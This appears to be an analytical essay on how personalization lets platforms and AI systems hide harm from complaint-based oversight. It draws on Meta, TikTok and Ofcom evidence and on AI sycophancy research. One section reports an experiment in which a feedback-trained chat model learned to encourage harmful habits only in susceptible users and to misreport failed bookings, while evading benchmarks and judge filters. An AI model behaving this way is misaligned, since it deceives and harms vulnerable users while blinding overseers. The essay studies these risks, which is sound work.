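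Blocking is reasonable and works faster than reporting, but it adds nothing to a moderation queue. A ranker like X's, which penalizes likely blocks as well as likely reports, can still learn from blocks. It can therefore become good at steering posts away from their critics even if almost nobody complains.

People don't report for several reasons. Yale researchers who worked with Facebook on its reporting forms held focus groups with 50 teenagers aged 13 to 15. In their slides, which are among the documents Béjar released, they explain that the word "report" suggested authority or getting into trouble. Facebook tried "This post is a problem" instead. The researchers also write that the teenagers didn't think everything needed reporting because they would just tell a friend, and that many children didn't know about the reporting system.

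Some users try reporting and give up. Béjar told Tsuji that whenever his daughter reported a sexist comment, Instagram either didn't answer or replied that the comment broke no rules. Eventually she stopped reporting, and many of her friends had similar experiences. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram responds to reports of extremist and hateful content. According to Israel National News, Instagram left 93% of the reported content up. In 20 cases, Instagram said it didn't have the capacity to review the report. Users who learn that reporting achieves nothing have less reason to do it again, so poor handling of complaints can reduce the number of complaints.

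A platform can also change the number of reports it receives by changing its reporting form. Béjar testified that when Facebook began reworking its tools for bullying and harassment, 11% of the 13- and 14-year-olds who were offered the questions completed them, and that 82% did by the time it had finished, even though the final version had more steps. A randomized comparison in late 2012 found a much smaller gain, from 77% with the old form to 80% with the new one, so the two sets of figures evidently measure different things. When Béjar returned in 2019, he found that almost all of the redesign work was gone.

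The First Judicial District Court has ordered Meta to provide a clearly visible, easy way to report unwanted sexual advances, in language suited to adolescents, and to give prompt feedback to anyone who uses it. It also ordered Meta to have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation involving New Mexico users within 48 hours. If the order works, reports should go up, and an overseer who treats reports as a measure of harm would conclude that Instagram had become more dangerous.

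### Who reports

Low reporting would matter less if everybody reported at the same rate, but Raval's fraud cases showed that some communities complain less than others.

The Yale slides cover 402,269 Facebook users aged 13 or 14 who reported something between September and December 2012, and 68% of them were girls. Among those who said that someone was bothering or bullying them in a post, 60% were girls. Yet in BEEF, 14.4% of boys aged 13 to 15 had been the target of bullying in the past week, compared with 8.6% of girls. These figures come from different platforms, nine years apart, so they can't give a reporting rate for each sex. But if bullying on Facebook in 2012 followed a similar pattern, girls reported a much larger share of the bullying they experienced than boys did, and an overseer relying on reports would have wrongly concluded that girls were bullied more.

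In the slimming-pill example, almost all complaints come from people the advertisement didn't harm, but the same data suggest that bystanders may make few of the complaints on Facebook. Among young teenagers who wanted something removed, only 0.4% for photos and 1.4% for written posts said they wanted to help someone else. A further 13% and 19% said the item shouldn't be on Facebook. Some of these were presumably bystanders, but most people were objecting to something they disliked or that was about themselves. If bystanders make few of the complaints, removing them from the audience can't hide much.

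This probably depends on the kind of content. A photo from a party mostly concerns the people in it, while a misleading advertisement can annoy anybody who sees it. BEEF also suggests that witnesses aren't always passive. Impersonation prompted the most action, followed by being bullied and then seeing someone else bullied. Much of that action was presumably blocking.

### Children in the UK before and after new safety rules

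Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed children before and after online services took on new duties to protect them in July 2025, and reported both sets of results in its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026). In the later survey, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen harmful content online in the past month. This had changed little since the duties came into force, according to *Nearly three quarters of 11 to 17 year olds saw harmful content* (2026), a local news report on the findings.

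What did change was the response to complaints. The Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of reporting harmful content among 11-17 year olds* (2026), which presents Ofcom's data, compares what happened after children reported something:

| Outcome of the report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The platform said it would look into it | 13% | 27% |
| Nothing had happened yet | 26% | 14% |
| The platform removed the content | 41% | 27% |

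A regulator that judged platforms by how promptly they answer complaints would see improvement in the first two rows. Meanwhile, about as many children as before were seeing harmful content, and fewer of those who reported it got it taken down. The drop in removals might have an innocent explanation, for example if platforms had already removed the most obvious violations and children were reporting more doubtful cases. These removal rates are far above Béjar's 2%, but the two aren't really comparable, because these rates rest on children's own accounts and concern content harmful enough for a child to report in a survey about harm.

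### Harms that surveys miss as well

A survey can reveal unreported harm because it doesn't depend on complaints, but only if people recognized the harm. Of the three people who bought the slimming pill, the one who is sure the advertisement was dishonest would say so in a survey. The one who blames her own willpower might mention the wasted money if asked about money, but probably not if asked about misleading advertisements. The one with undiagnosed liver damage would report nothing in either case.

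The wording of several BEEF questions excludes receptive users. One asks whether people have seen nudity "that you didn't want to see", and another asks about violent images "that bothered you". These questions make sense for finding bad experiences. But if Instagram got better at showing violent videos only to people who enjoy them, the survey would show an improvement, as would the report count, whether or not the videos were harming those people.

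The question about false or misleading content has a similar problem, because somebody who believes a false claim will say they haven't seen one. People aged 45 and over had the lowest rates for 21 of the 22 problems. Among them, 31.2% had encountered at least one of the five problems they were asked about, compared with 57.3% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Older people may use Instagram less or follow gentler accounts, but a low rate for misinformation could also mean that they recognized less of it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

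Surveys also provide little information about how personalized the exposure was. In Ofcom's research, 35% of the children who had seen harmful content came across it while scrolling their feed. The Lisbon Council's *Functionalities linked to exposure of harmful content 11-17 years old* (2026) reports that exposure through feeds stayed fairly stable between the two surveys, while exposure through comments rose from 14% to 21%. Every child's feed is personalized to some degree, so knowing that an item appeared in a feed doesn't show whether the platform picked it because the child seemed likely to welcome it.

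Even a survey that asks where harm happened can miss the role of personalization. Of the people in BEEF who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said the advances came through direct messages, and 93.8% said the sender was a stranger. Direct messages don't come from a feed ranker, but a recommendation may have led the stranger to the recipient. The First Judicial District Court quotes an internal Meta document from June 2019, according to which 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "Groomers" belonged to teenagers. Recipients have no way of knowing whether a recommendation led the sender to them, so no survey question could find this out.

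A platform can link survey answers to its own records of what each person saw. Instagram planned to do this with its BEEF survey, using records of how long each person spent on the app and how much content associated with negative social comparison they had viewed. Meta later did something similar in a study of teenagers and body image. Researchers can use such records to compare what people report with what the system showed them, including people who noticed nothing wrong.

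## Experiments with systems trained on user reactions

Researchers can only guess from surveys and usage records which users were susceptible to a harmful output, but in an experiment they can decide this in advance. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did so with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a chat model on thumbs up and thumbs down, and it learned to give harmful answers to the few users who rewarded them while answering everyone else properly.

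The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round it held conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made answers like those rated thumbs up more likely and answers like those rated thumbs down less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

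The experiments used four settings. In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling or drinking and say they badly want to carry on. In the booking setting, users ask for a flight or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that users can't see. In the advice setting, users wonder whether to try something risky for the first time. In the politics setting, users ask a question that reveals their opinion.

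At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. The original model had behaved almost perfectly except in some advice conversations, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medication from work to sell was a clever plan, and it told customers that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A customer who gives up the trip never learns that the booking failed, so they have no reason to complain.

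### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population, since it is unrealistic for every user to reward bad advice. Each conversation opened with notes about the user, much like an assistant's memory. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

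Simple arithmetic shows why training leads there. Suppose 10,000 people ask a therapy assistant whether to keep drinking, and 200 of them are susceptible. Those 200 give encouragement a thumbs up and honest advice a thumbs down, and the other 9,800 do the reverse.

| What the assistant does | Thumbs down | People it encourages to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 200 | 0 |
| Encourages everyone | 9,800 | 10,000 |
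| Encourages only susceptible users | 0 | 200 |

Only the last policy gets a perfect rating. An overseer who watched the thumbs-down count would see it drop from 200 to zero as the assistant went from harming nobody to harming 200 people. Real ratings would be far noisier, since most people don't rate most answers, but the incentive is the same as in a feed that learns to avoid complaints.

The model also learned to tell users apart without the word "gullible". In one follow-up test, the two kinds of user differed only in their favorite color. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and to treat those who liked blue properly, and it did so faster than with the original notes. In another test, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out each user's type from the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of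 those with the rest. Half the users in these follow-up tests were susceptible, so the tests don't establish that the model could use such subtle cues to pick out susceptible users when they make up only 2% of the total.

### Why average scores missed it

Williams and colleagues then tested the trained models on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. Models trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the starting model.

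The benchmarks missed the harmful behavior partly because of dilution. A test whose users matched the therapy population could register harmful answers in at most 2% of cases, and the benchmarks included no therapy patients with background notes, so nothing in them triggered the behavior. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the scores often didn't change even for models trained only on susceptible users. The sycophancy tests use quiz questions and ask for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics, and a model can respond sensibly to these while still encouraging someone to drink.

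A language model judge could recognize most of the overt harm when it read conversations like those used in training. It was much less reliable at detecting subtle steering, as in the booking setting. Only the developer has such conversations, so an outside evaluator can't easily run this check.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to change the therapy model's behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's benchmark scores. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the model had become safer.

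Williams and colleagues also had a judge model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This reduced the harm in some settings, though none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer customers away from booking instead. This happened even though the judge's instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

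### How far the result carries

The researchers wrote the rules for how simulated users gave feedback. They made the booking tool fail every time and, in the advice setting, made risky choices turn out pleasantly. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same small Llama model that they were training, so the model may have partly learned how to please Llama. They found similar harmful behavior with Google's Gemma-2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

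Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real users too costly and ethically doubtful. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers. That is a reasonable argument that targeting could happen, but we can't infer from it how often it does. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers. Those models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that work on people in general.

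*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real people's ratings reward agreement, using three collections of human choices between AI answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest there was no difference. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. This is a much weaker pull toward flattery than in the simulation.

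The preference for agreement again varied considerably around the average. When Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. The preference was also stronger among people who had signaled that they were not open to disagreement. If a model could identify these people, training on their votes would reward it for agreeing with them in particular, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test whether any model learned to do so.

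Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grades from an AI judge. When the grading instructions emphasized values such as empathy or social harmony, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. So developers may train some flattery into a model even without asking users anything.

### Recommenders that change what people want

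A system can also improve its ratings by making users easier to please, as Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service did. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a media recommender in a small simulation using Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The recommender learned to choose items that shifted simulated users' preferences, because those shifts increased its later reward.

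In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect manipulation of users' preferences before a recommender goes live. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. In simulation, they penalized recommenders for pushing preferences too far from their natural course. These recommenders avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

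Someone whose preferences have shifted may not report a video she would once have reported. However, both sets of researchers had to assume how preferences respond to content or estimate it from data, and real people's preferences may change less easily than those of simulated users.

### Whether people rate flattery higher

Trials with human participants can test whether people harmed by an answer are likely to rate it down. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known of these trials, three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

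After the live chats, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering assistant more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. If they had been able to rate replies with a thumbs up or down, the harmful answers would presumably have received better ratings.

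Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. Not many seemed to notice the bias. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which has the same title, people who had talked to the flattering model were about as likely to mention its objectivity as those who had talked to the other one. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found something similar in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, though talking to the agreeable ones made them more extreme and more certain.

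A weakness of Cheng and colleagues' live study is that the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Many people would rate such a chatbot lower whether or not they prefer flattery. Nobody independently judged the participants' own conflicts either, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been right.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After short chats with flattering, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% of 500 participants most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most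 useful advice.

The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with an assigned chatbot every other day. Compared with users of the neutral version, users of the flattering version found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. This small difference is a good example of an unrecognized harm. Someone who finds her friends slightly less rewarding than she did last month has little reason to suspect the chatbot and no reason to give any single conversation a thumbs down. The researchers could detect the change only because they had randomly assigned people to different chatbots.

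Neither research team found that these effects were confined to an obviously vulnerable group. Ibrahim and colleagues checked, among other things, whether the effects were concentrated in people with weaker social ties or more prior trust in AI, and found that they were not. Flattery therefore differs somewhat from the therapy simulation. If nearly everyone responds to flattery, a system can win good ratings by flattering everyone, and the harm will not show up in complaints even though the system targets no one.

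### Limits to the appeal of flattery

More flattery doesn't always produce better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two instructed to flatter mildly or heavily. In a benchmark where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the heavily flattering version with 8.7%.

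People who discussed policy questions with the accurate version trusted it less than the default and were less satisfied with it, rating it 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41. The two flattering versions did no better than the default, which was already rather agreeable. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore have a reason not to make the assistant more accurate, but not necessarily a reason to make it worse. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. They also couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the disagreement or to a cooler tone, so part of the gap might close if the accurate version were warmer.

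Trust may fall when flattery becomes too obvious. Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then declined. People can recognize strong flattery when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots far higher sycophancy scores than less sycophantic ones. Those who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, while those who found it excited tended to trust it more. Training a system on ratings could therefore discourage groveling but preserve enthusiasm, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

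Some users do object without being asked, and the backlash against one ChatGPT update in 2025 led OpenAI to withdraw it. Others like being flattered. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found that about 10% were positive about it. People who discuss sycophancy online have already noticed it, so they are a poor guide to how many users notice it.

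Users who see that something went wrong may blame themselves rather than the chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because their questions weren't open-ended enough. These are remarks from only two participants, but neither would have been likely to complain about the chatbot.

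### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

The therapy model could single out susceptible users because it had notes about them, and commercial assistants with memory keep notes too. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without this history.

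When the models received a memory profile, a short summary of the user, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation history had an effect but the profile didn't. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the history, so a developer can apparently give a model memory without making it more agreeable. Some models also became more agreeable when given conversations unrelated to the user, which suggests that any long chat can have this effect.

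Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 prepared messages from fictional users. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. A conversation with a different fictional person also increased agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it.

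An assistant with memory can also be wrong about past conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, tests whether a model goes along with a user who misremembers an earlier conversation, and whether it accepts false facts and exaggerated value claims. If the woman planning her wedding says the assistant approved the slimming pill in March, and it wrongly agrees, she will probably take that as confirmation and not report the error.

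*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the added agreement mostly doesn't depend on who the user is. Only 5.5% of the sycophantic cases were specific to particular profiles, meaning that no more than a quarter of the fictional users triggered sycophancy on the same question. Most cases arose with most profiles, which is reassuring for oversight because a tester could find them by attaching almost any invented profile to the question. These experiments support the part of the argument that says personal context can make answers more agreeable, but they provide little evidence that current models give their worst answers mainly to the people least likely to object.

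### When personalization adds little

Experiments on persuasion have found little or no benefit from personalizing messages, which is another reason for caution about assuming that data about a person lets assistants and advertisers do them much more harm. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor political messages using up to nine facts about each recipient, and the messages were on average no more effective than one well-written generic message. A later large study led by Hackenburg found a comparatively small benefit from personalization.

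Other results are more favorable to tailoring. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, reports that matching a message to the reader's political side made no difference, but that some studies using psychological traits found an effect. Salvi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, ran a randomized trial of debates in which some opponents received personal information about the participant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had such information, while other large studies found that microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Showing that the personal information helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, rather than with human debaters.

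These findings count against the idea that an assistant can talk someone into almost anything once it knows their age and politics. They matter less for the claim about complaints, which depends on who sees an output and doesn't require a tailored argument. The persuasion experiments varied the message, not who saw it. Even the therapy model didn't need to be unusually persuasive, since its susceptible users had already said what they wanted to hear.

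Their averages could also hide a small susceptible group. If tailoring raised agreement by 20 percentage points among 2% of participants and had no effect on the rest, the overall average would rise by only 0.4 points, and detecting that would require a very large sample. But we would also expect an average close to zero if there were no such group.

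## Recommendation feeds and targeted advertising in use

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed samples of what those teenagers had seen on the app over three months. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the Reuters report that made the study public in October 2025. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. These posts prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image.

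The 223 teenagers were 19% of the total, but they would have received 43% of these posts if each teenager in the two groups saw about the same number of posts overall. On that assumption, these posts would make up an average of 4.7% of what all 1,149 teenagers saw. Anyone who saw only that average wouldn't know that some teenagers were getting more than twice that share.

The posts did not break Instagram's rules, so reporting one would not have got it removed. Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers did not find this surprising, because Meta had built the tools to catch rule violations and had only recently started work on an algorithm for this kind of material. Meta found the pattern by asking people how they felt and then having someone look at their feeds.

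The researchers warned that they could not tell whether Instagram had made these teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad had sought out such posts. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025.

Either way, the posts went disproportionately to people who felt worse after using the app. The study doesn't show that these teenagers were less likely to complain. They had noticed feeling bad, so they had at least partly recognized the harm, if Instagram caused it. But that feeling would be hard to express in a report about any one picture of a thin woman in a bikini.

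### Do feeds push harmful posts or follow demand?

The best evidence on this question comes from a randomized experiment on a TikTok-like video platform in India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) had the platform replace the personalized feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept their usual feeds. The experiment tracked "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that software rated as abusive. Many of these posts attacked India's Muslim minority.

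| Users, by how many toxic posts they had viewed before | Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalized feed | Toxic posts viewed in a month, random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 38 | about 19 |
| Fewest | 10 | 13 |
| Average user | 19 | about 14 |

With personalization, the heaviest viewers saw nearly four times as many toxic posts as the lightest, compared with about one and a half times as many without it. This is good evidence that personalization shifts exposure toward receptive people. The lightest viewers, who are presumably the most likely to report toxic posts, saw 30% more of them without personalization.

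Kalra also found plenty of evidence that the feed reflects what users already want. When the heaviest viewers got random posts, they viewed 23% fewer posts overall, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Users with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Their political attitudes at the end of the study were indistinguishable from those of people with ordinary feeds. In Kalra's model of user behavior, cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% cuts sharing of them by only 0.16%. Kalra concludes that existing tastes explain most of what users do.

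The algorithm increased the number of toxic posts people viewed without making them like such posts much more. It also kept them on the platform longer, since the average user with a random feed spent 35% less time there. The claim that personalization can hide harmful outputs from complaint-based oversight requires only that the feed sort people by taste, which it can do without changing their tastes.

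Hateful posts differ from the slimming-pill advertisement because the person who welcomes the post is usually not the person it harms. A video threatening Muslims may encourage a viewer who enjoys it to harass his Muslim neighbors, but a feed that shows the video mainly to people like him gives those neighbors little chance to see and report it. Kalra measured viewing and sharing rather than complaints, so the effect on reporting is an inference.

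### What test accounts find

Researchers who can't get a platform to run an experiment often create their own accounts and record what the feed shows them. Automated accounts that follow recommendations end up at increasingly extreme content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content in other ways, for example from other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to try to explain this difference in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Unlike an automated account, which accepts whatever is recommended, most simulated users rarely chose extreme content even when the system offered it, because they didn't much like it. The system learned from their choices and could end up recommending such content less.

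This suggests that test accounts reveal what a feed would give someone who keeps watching, and such people may be only a small minority of users. That minority matters here, so audits are worth taking seriously even though typical users see something milder.

More recent audits simulate users' preferences. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. Each account first searched either for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", or for help, such as "depression help". A language model then controlled how long the account watched each video. One set of accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than usual and skipped everything else. Another set did the reverse, and a third watched every video for about seven seconds.

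Mental health videos came to fill about 45% of the feeds of accounts that lingered on them, compared with 11–13% for accounts that avoided them and 16–20% for accounts that treated everything alike. An account's searches made little difference to these shares but affected the mix of supportive and harmful videos. Accounts that lingered received more supportive videos than harmful ones if they had searched for help, and more harmful ones if they had expressed distress. Accounts that avoided mental health videos saw fewer of them, but about the same proportion were harmful.

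The accounts never pressed "like" or followed anyone, so watch time alone was enough to fill a feed. But watch time, like an angry reply, can be a misleading sign of interest. Someone may keep watching a video about self-harm because it horrifies her, and then report it.

Jamie and colleagues used software to label the videos, and it was only moderately accurate at spotting harmful ones. The software needed about seven seconds to classify a video, so even the accounts meant to avoid unwanted videos watched each one for that long. A person could swipe away much sooner, so the audit may understate how well avoidance works.

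Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran a similar audit in France, Italy and Sweden using accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. When the accounts searched for keywords related to harm, 35–56% of the results were harmful. When they went back to scrolling, the level of harmful content in the feed returned to roughly what it had been before. In the other audit, a single day of searching affected the feed for the whole week. A likely reason is that Jamie and colleagues' accounts watched each search result they opened for 10 to 15 seconds, whereas Saffari and Pierri's accounts scrolled on after a second or less.

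Even without any searches, between about 23% and 49% of the content shown to the accounts counted as harmful, depending on country and age. Saffari and Pierri defined harm broadly, and sexually suggestive videos were the largest category. A language model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

### What real users' feeds contain

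Researchers who use donated data don't have to imitate a person. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews a study that used donated records of more than a million TikTok videos. People with eating disorders were slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. The feed also gave them more videos that openly promoted eating disorders, whether or not they had pressed "like" on such videos.

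Most of these people didn't ask for these videos in the sense of liking them, but they may have in the sense of watching them. In interviews covered by the review, people described feeds that escalated after very little engagement, and researchers identified "morbid curiosity" as one theme. The review also describes the evidence that TikTok makes eating disorders worse over time as limited. Experiments have found that such videos lower young women's satisfaction with their bodies in the short term, but one of the few longer studies, which tracked 229 Belgian girls over about nine months, found no significant effect in either direction between TikTok use and body image. That study was too small to detect modest effects.

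People looking for help may also receive harmful videos. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) examined 250 prominent TikTok posts with hashtags about recovering from an eating disorder, and found that half contained elements that promote eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. They also collected a month of TikTok records from 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders. Participants who received more recovery videos also received many more videos promoting eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.81 after adjusting for overall TikTok use. With only 42 people, the study can't settle whether TikTok links the two kinds of video or whether the same people watch both. But harm from a video with a recovery hashtag may well go unrecognized, because the viewer has reason to believe the video is meant to help.

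Personalization hides harm best when it accurately matches content to people's preferences. A feed that keeps showing people things they don't want should attract more complaints. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok users may struggle to make the feed stop showing them a type of content, partly because the most effective control, the "Not Interested" button, is hard to find. As long as the feed is this slow to respond, some people who dislike harmful videos will keep seeing them, and some will report them. This evidence suggests that TikTok's feed concentrates harmful videos on people who linger over them but still shows them to some people who don't want them.

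### Scam advertisements and the people who click them

Complaints are better documented for advertising, because internal Meta documents describe both the targeting and the reports. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described these documents in late 2025, in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes has republished. In a document from December 2024, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability that they were committing fraud.

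The documents also note that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match ads to people's interests. This can happen without anyone intending to exploit them. The system treats a click on an offer of guaranteed investment returns as a sign of interest in such offers, which honest brokers rarely make.

Horwitz tested Meta's ad system by buying ads that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. More than 20,000 people saw them in a week, and over three dozen got in touch, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Meta's software had offered to write more versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and to spend the budget on whichever got the best response. Horwitz declined. If a fraudster had accepted, the software would have looked for the wording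 that worked best, possibly on people who were short of money, without the fraudster having to choose them.

User reports did little to stop fraud on Meta's platforms. By 2023, safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, and staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%. These figures cover messages rather than advertisements, so they can't be combined directly with the figures on scam ads.

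Reuters describes a case in which somebody took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter reported it repeatedly and asked her friends to do the same. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. By then, at least five of her military contacts had lost money, including one who lost C$40,000 and told Reuters he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. The people who complained knew about the hack, unlike those who lost money. Bystanders therefore made the reports that complaint-based oversight relies on, but the platform failed to act on them promptly.

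Complaints also decided which advertisers got attention inside Meta. In 2025 an employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams that week. This is a sensible way to pick an obvious target, but it tends to pick fraudsters whose ads reach many people who aren't fooled. A fraudster whose ads reached only likely victims could take more money and never appear in the report. Appearing in it did not guarantee removal either. When Reuters checked five accounts named in one edition, two were still live more than six months later.

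Reports can also fail because the platform's rules don't cover the harm. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. A presentation described the rest as violating the spirit of the policy but not the letter. These included fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to represent large technology companies.

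### What a 58% fall in reports can mean

Meta objected that the documents gave "a selective view". Stone told Reuters that the company had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% worldwide in 18 months, and had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Meta told the consumer group Which? that reports had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months, and Fortune (2025) quotes Stone as putting the fall over 15 months at "well over 50%". These figures for the fall in reports are all percentages, given without the number of reports.

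A 58% fall in reports means harm fell only if the number of reports per harm fell by less than 58%. Reports could fall because there are fewer scams, because scam ads reach people less likely to report them, or because people have given up reporting.

There is some evidence of fewer scams. Stone said that advertisers whose identity Meta considers verified now account for 70% of its revenue, up from 55% the year before, and Meta's own analyses found that unverified advertisers cause a disproportionate share of the harm. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. This probably affected the number of reports. But Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband.

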